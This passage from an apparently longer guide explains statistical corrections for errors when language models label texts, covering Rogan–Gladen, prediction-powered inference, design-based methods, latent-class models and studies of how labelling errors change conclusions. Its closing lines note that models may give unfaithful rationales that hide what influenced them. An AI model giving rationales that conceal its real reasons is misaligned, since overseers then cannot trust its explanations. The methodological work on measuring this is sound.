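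### The Rogan–Gladen correction

The same arithmetic can run backwards. The observed rate is made up of true cases found and non-cases wrongly included:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.10 + 0.92 − 1) ÷ (0.85 + 0.92 − 1) = 0.02 ÷ 0.77, or about 2.6%. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language models used as judges.

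Lee and colleagues also show when the uncorrected rate is too high or too low. It is correct only when the true rate equals (1 − specificity) ÷ (2 − sensitivity − specificity), about 35% here. The classifier overestimates lower rates and underestimates higher ones. If its error rates are similar for every code, an uncorrected table will make the reasons look more evenly spread than they are.

### How uncertain the corrected rate is

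The researcher has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from texts with human labels, and the uncertainty in those estimates carries over to the result. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give the variance as

[p(1 − p) ÷ n + (1 − θ)² × Sp(1 − Sp) ÷ m₀ + θ² × Se(1 − Se) ÷ m₁] ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)²

Here p is the observed rate among n machine-labelled texts, θ is the corrected rate, and Se and Sp are the machine labeller's sensitivity and specificity. People have labelled m₁ texts that cite the reason and m₀ that don't. Labelling more texts by machine reduces only the first term.

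If the two error rates were known exactly, the 95% interval for the example would run from 1.8% to 3.4%. If they are estimated from 100 texts that cite retaliation and 200 that don't, it runs from zero to about 7%. Nearly all the extra width comes from uncertainty about specificity, because almost none of the texts in the study cite retaliation. With 2,000 texts that don't cite retaliation instead of 200, the interval would run from 0.9% to 4.3%.

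The classifier may not be worth using. People could instead label 300 rationales drawn at random from the study, which would estimate the 2.6% rate to within about 1.8 points. Lee and colleagues worked out when corrected machine labels do better than the same number of human labels alone. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 0.85, even when half the texts are true cases. If both are 0.90, the true rate must be between 17% and 83%. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two answers. None met the condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1 mini met it on an easier benchmark.

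The original 1978 interval is also unreliable in small samples, according to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*. Lee and colleagues use an adjusted version. Another option is to resample, as for kappa, but from both the study texts and the human-labelled texts.

### Impossible values

The formula gives a negative rate whenever the observed rate is below 1 − specificity. With a specificity of 0.92, a classifier should flag at least 8% of texts even if none of them cites the reason. If it flags only 6%, the corrected rate is −2.6%. An observed rate above the sensitivity gives a result over 100%. If sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, the classifier flags cases and non-cases at the same rate, and the formula divides by zero.

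In an example from Edwards and colleagues, one more or one fewer false positive in a small validation study would have changed the corrected estimate substantially. In a survey in East Africa, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. A separate validation study had found one false positive among 32 uninfected people. Correcting for test errors reduced the estimate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. The corrected estimate would have been 5.7% if the validation study had found no false positives, and −1.0% if it had found two.

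A negative estimate may be due only to a small validation sample. It can also mean that the error rates were measured on texts unlike those in the study, such as planted rationales that were harder to classify. Reporting the estimate as zero is reasonable, but the researcher should find out which explanation applies.

### Comparisons between groups

If a classifier has the same error rates for two models, the observed difference between them equals the true difference multiplied by Youden's J (sensitivity + specificity − 1). With a J of 0.77, a true gap of 20 points appears as about 15. The observed gap is smaller than the true one but in the same direction.

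Unequal error rates can create a gap from nothing. Suppose two models both cite fairness in 40% of their rationales, and specificity is 0.95 for both. One model states its reasons outright, so sensitivity is 0.90. The other tends to hint at them, and sensitivity is 0.60. The observed rates are

0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.05 = 39%

0.40 × 0.60 + 0.60 × 0.05 = 27%

Adding more machine labels would not remove this 12-point difference. Correcting each model's rate with the labelling error rates for that model gives 40% for both. But if the researcher pools the human labels and uses the average sensitivity of 0.75 for both models, the corrected rates are 49% and 31%, and the false difference grows to 17 points. The same problem can arise when comparing two prompts given to one model, if one prompt leads to shorter or vaguer rationales.

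Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found errors of this kind in real data. Judges marked answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions with known answers. In biology, Gemma was more accurate by 4.8 points, but the raw marks from one judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with shared error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval from 19 to 49 that excluded the true difference. Using separate error rates gave an interval that included the true difference but ran from 64 points behind to 53 ahead. The judge barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones (J was 0.09, against 0.38 for Qwen), and the correction divides by J, so a small J magnifies every error.

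In mathematics, the two models were almost equally accurate, and the judge's J did not differ detectably between them. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. A researcher who finds no significant difference in error rates therefore can't safely assume that the rates are equal, particularly when the models are close in accuracy. It is safer to have people label a sample from each model or condition.

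### Combining machine labels with a random human sample

Prediction-powered inference avoids estimating sensitivity and specificity. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start from the classifier's rate over all the texts, then subtract the average amount by which it exceeds the human rate in a random sample:

estimate = (1/N) Σ f(x̃ⱼ) − (1/n) Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)

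The first sum is over N texts with only machine labels f. The second is over n texts that also have human labels y. Yes counts as 1 and no as 0.

In an invented example, a judge finds fairness in 30% of 10,000 rationales. People label another 200, drawn at random from the same study. The judge finds fairness in 62 of these (31%) and people find it in 46 (23%). The judge's rate is 8 points too high, so the corrected estimate is 30 − 8 = 22%. If the judge and the people disagreed on 24 of the 200 rationales, the 95% interval is plus or minus 4.8 points. The human labels alone would give 23%, plus or minus 5.8 points. Using the judge's labels as well improves precision about as much as adding 100 human labels would.

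The estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is, but a bad judge can make it less precise than the human labels alone. A later version therefore gives the machine labels an adjustable weight λ:

estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate in all texts − judge's rate in the sample)

A weight of 1 gives the original estimate, and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that any fixed weight leaves the estimate unbiased, so the researcher can choose the one that gives the narrowest interval. In the example, that weight is about 0.65, and the margin falls to 4.1 points. In Fiedler's biology comparison, the weighted estimate put Gemma 14.9 points ahead, with an interval from 5.9 to 23.7. Gemma was ahead, but the true difference was 4.8 points, just below the interval.

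Design-based supervised learning corrects each text's label instead of the overall rate. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, replace the label with

corrected label = g + (R ÷ π) × (y − g)

where g is a prediction of the human label, based on the machine label and other information about the text. R is 1 if a person labelled the text and 0 if not, and π is the probability that the researcher would choose it for human labelling. A text without a human label keeps its prediction. For a text with one, the formula multiplies the prediction's error by 1 ÷ π, so that it also stands for similar texts that nobody checked. The corrected labels can be odd numbers such as −14, but their average is a valid estimate of the rate. They can also serve as the outcome in a regression that compares models or prompts.

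Because the formula uses π, people don't have to label every kind of text at the same rate. Take the earlier design for a classifier that finds retaliation in 1,500 of 30,000 rationales, with people checking 100 of the yes labels and 200 of the no labels. Suppose they find 20 false positives and two missed cases. Each false positive stands for 15 texts and each missed case for 142.5, so the corrected count is

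1,500 − 20 × 15 + 2 × 142.5 = 1,485

or 4.95%. A researcher who ignored the sampling would calculate a sensitivity of 80 ÷ 82, or 98%. With the proper weights, it is only 81%.

Egami and colleagues tested the method on existing datasets, using 100 human labels for each. On a misinformation dataset, a language model's labels were 78% accurate. The rate calculated from those labels alone was off by 9 percentage points, and the usual 95% interval contained the true rate in under 1% of trials, compared with 96% for the corrected interval. The improvement over using only human labels was modest. Adding the model's labels reduced the typical error from 5.0 to 4.3 points, about as much as 35 more human labels would have. On a toxicity dataset, where the machine labels were 57% accurate, the error fell only from 5.0 to 4.9 points.

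Both methods depend on a random sample from the texts under study. Suppose half the rationales in a study cite fairness, but the human-labelled texts come from an older collection in which a quarter did. If the classifier has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70, the basic prediction-powered estimate would be 40%. Rogan–Gladen would still give 50%, provided the classifier's error rates were the same in both collections. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason. But someone who already has all the rationales can draw a random sample from them, which removes the advantage. According to Fiedler, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found in simulations that the weighted prediction-powered estimate was more precise, especially with poor judges.

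The choice between prediction-powered and design-based methods is less clear. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) found that the design-based method performed unexpectedly badly on some datasets, but could not identify what those datasets had in common. Both methods also assume that the human labels are correct. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) relaxes this assumption by having experts decide the correct labels for a random share of the human-labelled items and adding a second correction for the errors they find. A researcher who wants to keep adding human labels until the confidence interval is narrow enough needs a method designed for checking results repeatedly, such as the one in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026).

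### Correcting without human labels

Latent-class models estimate the true rate from machine labels alone. Dawid and Skene proposed the best-known version in 1979. If three judges label every text yes or no, their answers can form eight patterns, which have seven independent frequencies. The model also has seven unknowns: the true rate, three sensitivities and three specificities. The researcher finds the values that best reproduce the frequencies. Hui and Walter showed in 1980 that two tests are enough if the researcher applies them to two populations with different true rates and each test has the same error rates in both. There are then six independent frequencies and six unknowns.

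Both approaches assume that the judges' errors are independent once the true label is fixed. If one judge misreads a rationale, the others must be no more likely than usual to misread it. Under this assumption, agreement among the judges is evidence of their accuracy.

Language models often share errors, and the calculation cannot detect this. Suppose 20% of rationales cite retaliation, and another 10% mention it politely without giving it as a reason. If every judge treats the polite mentions exactly like the real reasons, the answers will look the same as if 30% of rationales cited retaliation, so the calculation will give an estimate of 30% and overstate the judges' accuracy. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) shows that the problem remains even if the researcher knows each judge's error rates. When two of three judges tend to make the same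 mistakes, counting their votes as separate evidence can lead to the wrong label.

Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, weaken the assumption by requiring errors to be independent only among texts with the same true label and the same measured features, such as length, difficulty or a numerical summary of the content. This allows for texts that are hard for every judge to label. They recommend using models from different families with varied prompts, and using more than three judges so that researchers can test the assumption. But the method also requires each judge to distinguish cases from non-cases among texts with the same features. It can't correct an error that every judge makes on every polite mention.

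*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) calculates a range for the true rate instead of a single estimate, and allows for dependent errors. For example, if a judge says yes to 10% of texts and labels at least 85% of all the texts correctly, the true rate must be between 0% and 25%. This range is wide, and the 85% figure must itself be estimated or assumed.

Adding a few human labels to a latent-class model improves its estimate of the overall rate, but not always its classification of individual texts. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) examined cases in which the machine labels barely separated the two classes. Adding human labels for 5% of the texts lowered the model's score for ranking the rest from 0.65 to 0.52, where 0.50 is chance, because the model sometimes confused the two classes.

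### How often labelling errors change a conclusion

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models. They tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They ran each test with human labels and again with model labels, and counted the conclusion from model labels as wrong if it differed from the human-label one on whether there was a significant difference or on its direction.

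| Labels | Reported a false difference | Missed a real one | Reversed a real one | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% | 31.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.7% | 32.4% | 5.0% | 31.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% | 50.3% |
| Random | 8.0% | 93.0% | 4.3% | 52.6% |

The overall risk gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference. The most informative figures are in the second column, where GPT-4o's labels produced over three times as many false differences as random labels did. A model's errors can create false differences, as in the fairness example, because they depend on a text's content, which often differs between groups. Random errors affect both groups alike and tend to hide real differences.

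These rates are not a forecast for current studies, because the models are old and a result that moved from just below the significance threshold to just above it counted as wrong, even though the human-labelled result was itself uncertain. Better models would probably do better, but on one task even labels with an F1 score of 96% led to wrong conclusions 16% of the time. High agreement between people on a task didn't predict a low risk of wrong conclusions. A more recent reanalysis in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) found that labels from generative models reversed the sign of an effect in one study. Design-based correction brought every estimate to within about 0.02 of the human-labelled result, but the intervals were much wider when people had labelled only 10% or 20% of the texts.

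Baumann and colleagues found the same drawback. Corrections greatly reduced false differences but raised the share of real differences that the tests missed, by up to 60 percentage points. This is mostly because corrected intervals are wide enough to reflect the actual uncertainty, while uncorrected labels make results look more precise than they are. On average, 1,000 human labels with no machine labels gave the lowest overall risk, about 20%. Egami and colleagues found a small benefit from adding machine labels, so the two studies differ on whether they help. Neither supports the idea that thousands of machine labels can replace a decent human sample.

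Researchers can also manipulate results through their choice of labeller. By picking from the models and prompts tested, a researcher could have found a significant difference for 94.4% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed none.

### What to report

Recent advice from Fiedler, Lee and colleagues, and Baumann and colleagues mostly concerns judges that mark answers or label social science texts, but it carries over to rationales. A report should include:

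- the raw rate, the corrected rate and the method of correction
- how the researcher chose the texts for human labelling, and how many came from each model or condition
- sensitivity, specificity and J for each group compared, with intervals
- which sources of uncertainty the main interval covers
- every judge and prompt the researcher tried, and whether the choice came before the results

*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) lists software for the corrections. If J is low, or differs clearly between groups, Fiedler advises weakening the claim instead of looking for the method with the most favourable result.

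These corrections estimate what people would have found if they had read every text, so they don't address unfaithful rationales. Even a perfect correction would not reveal the professor's influence in the chemistry example.
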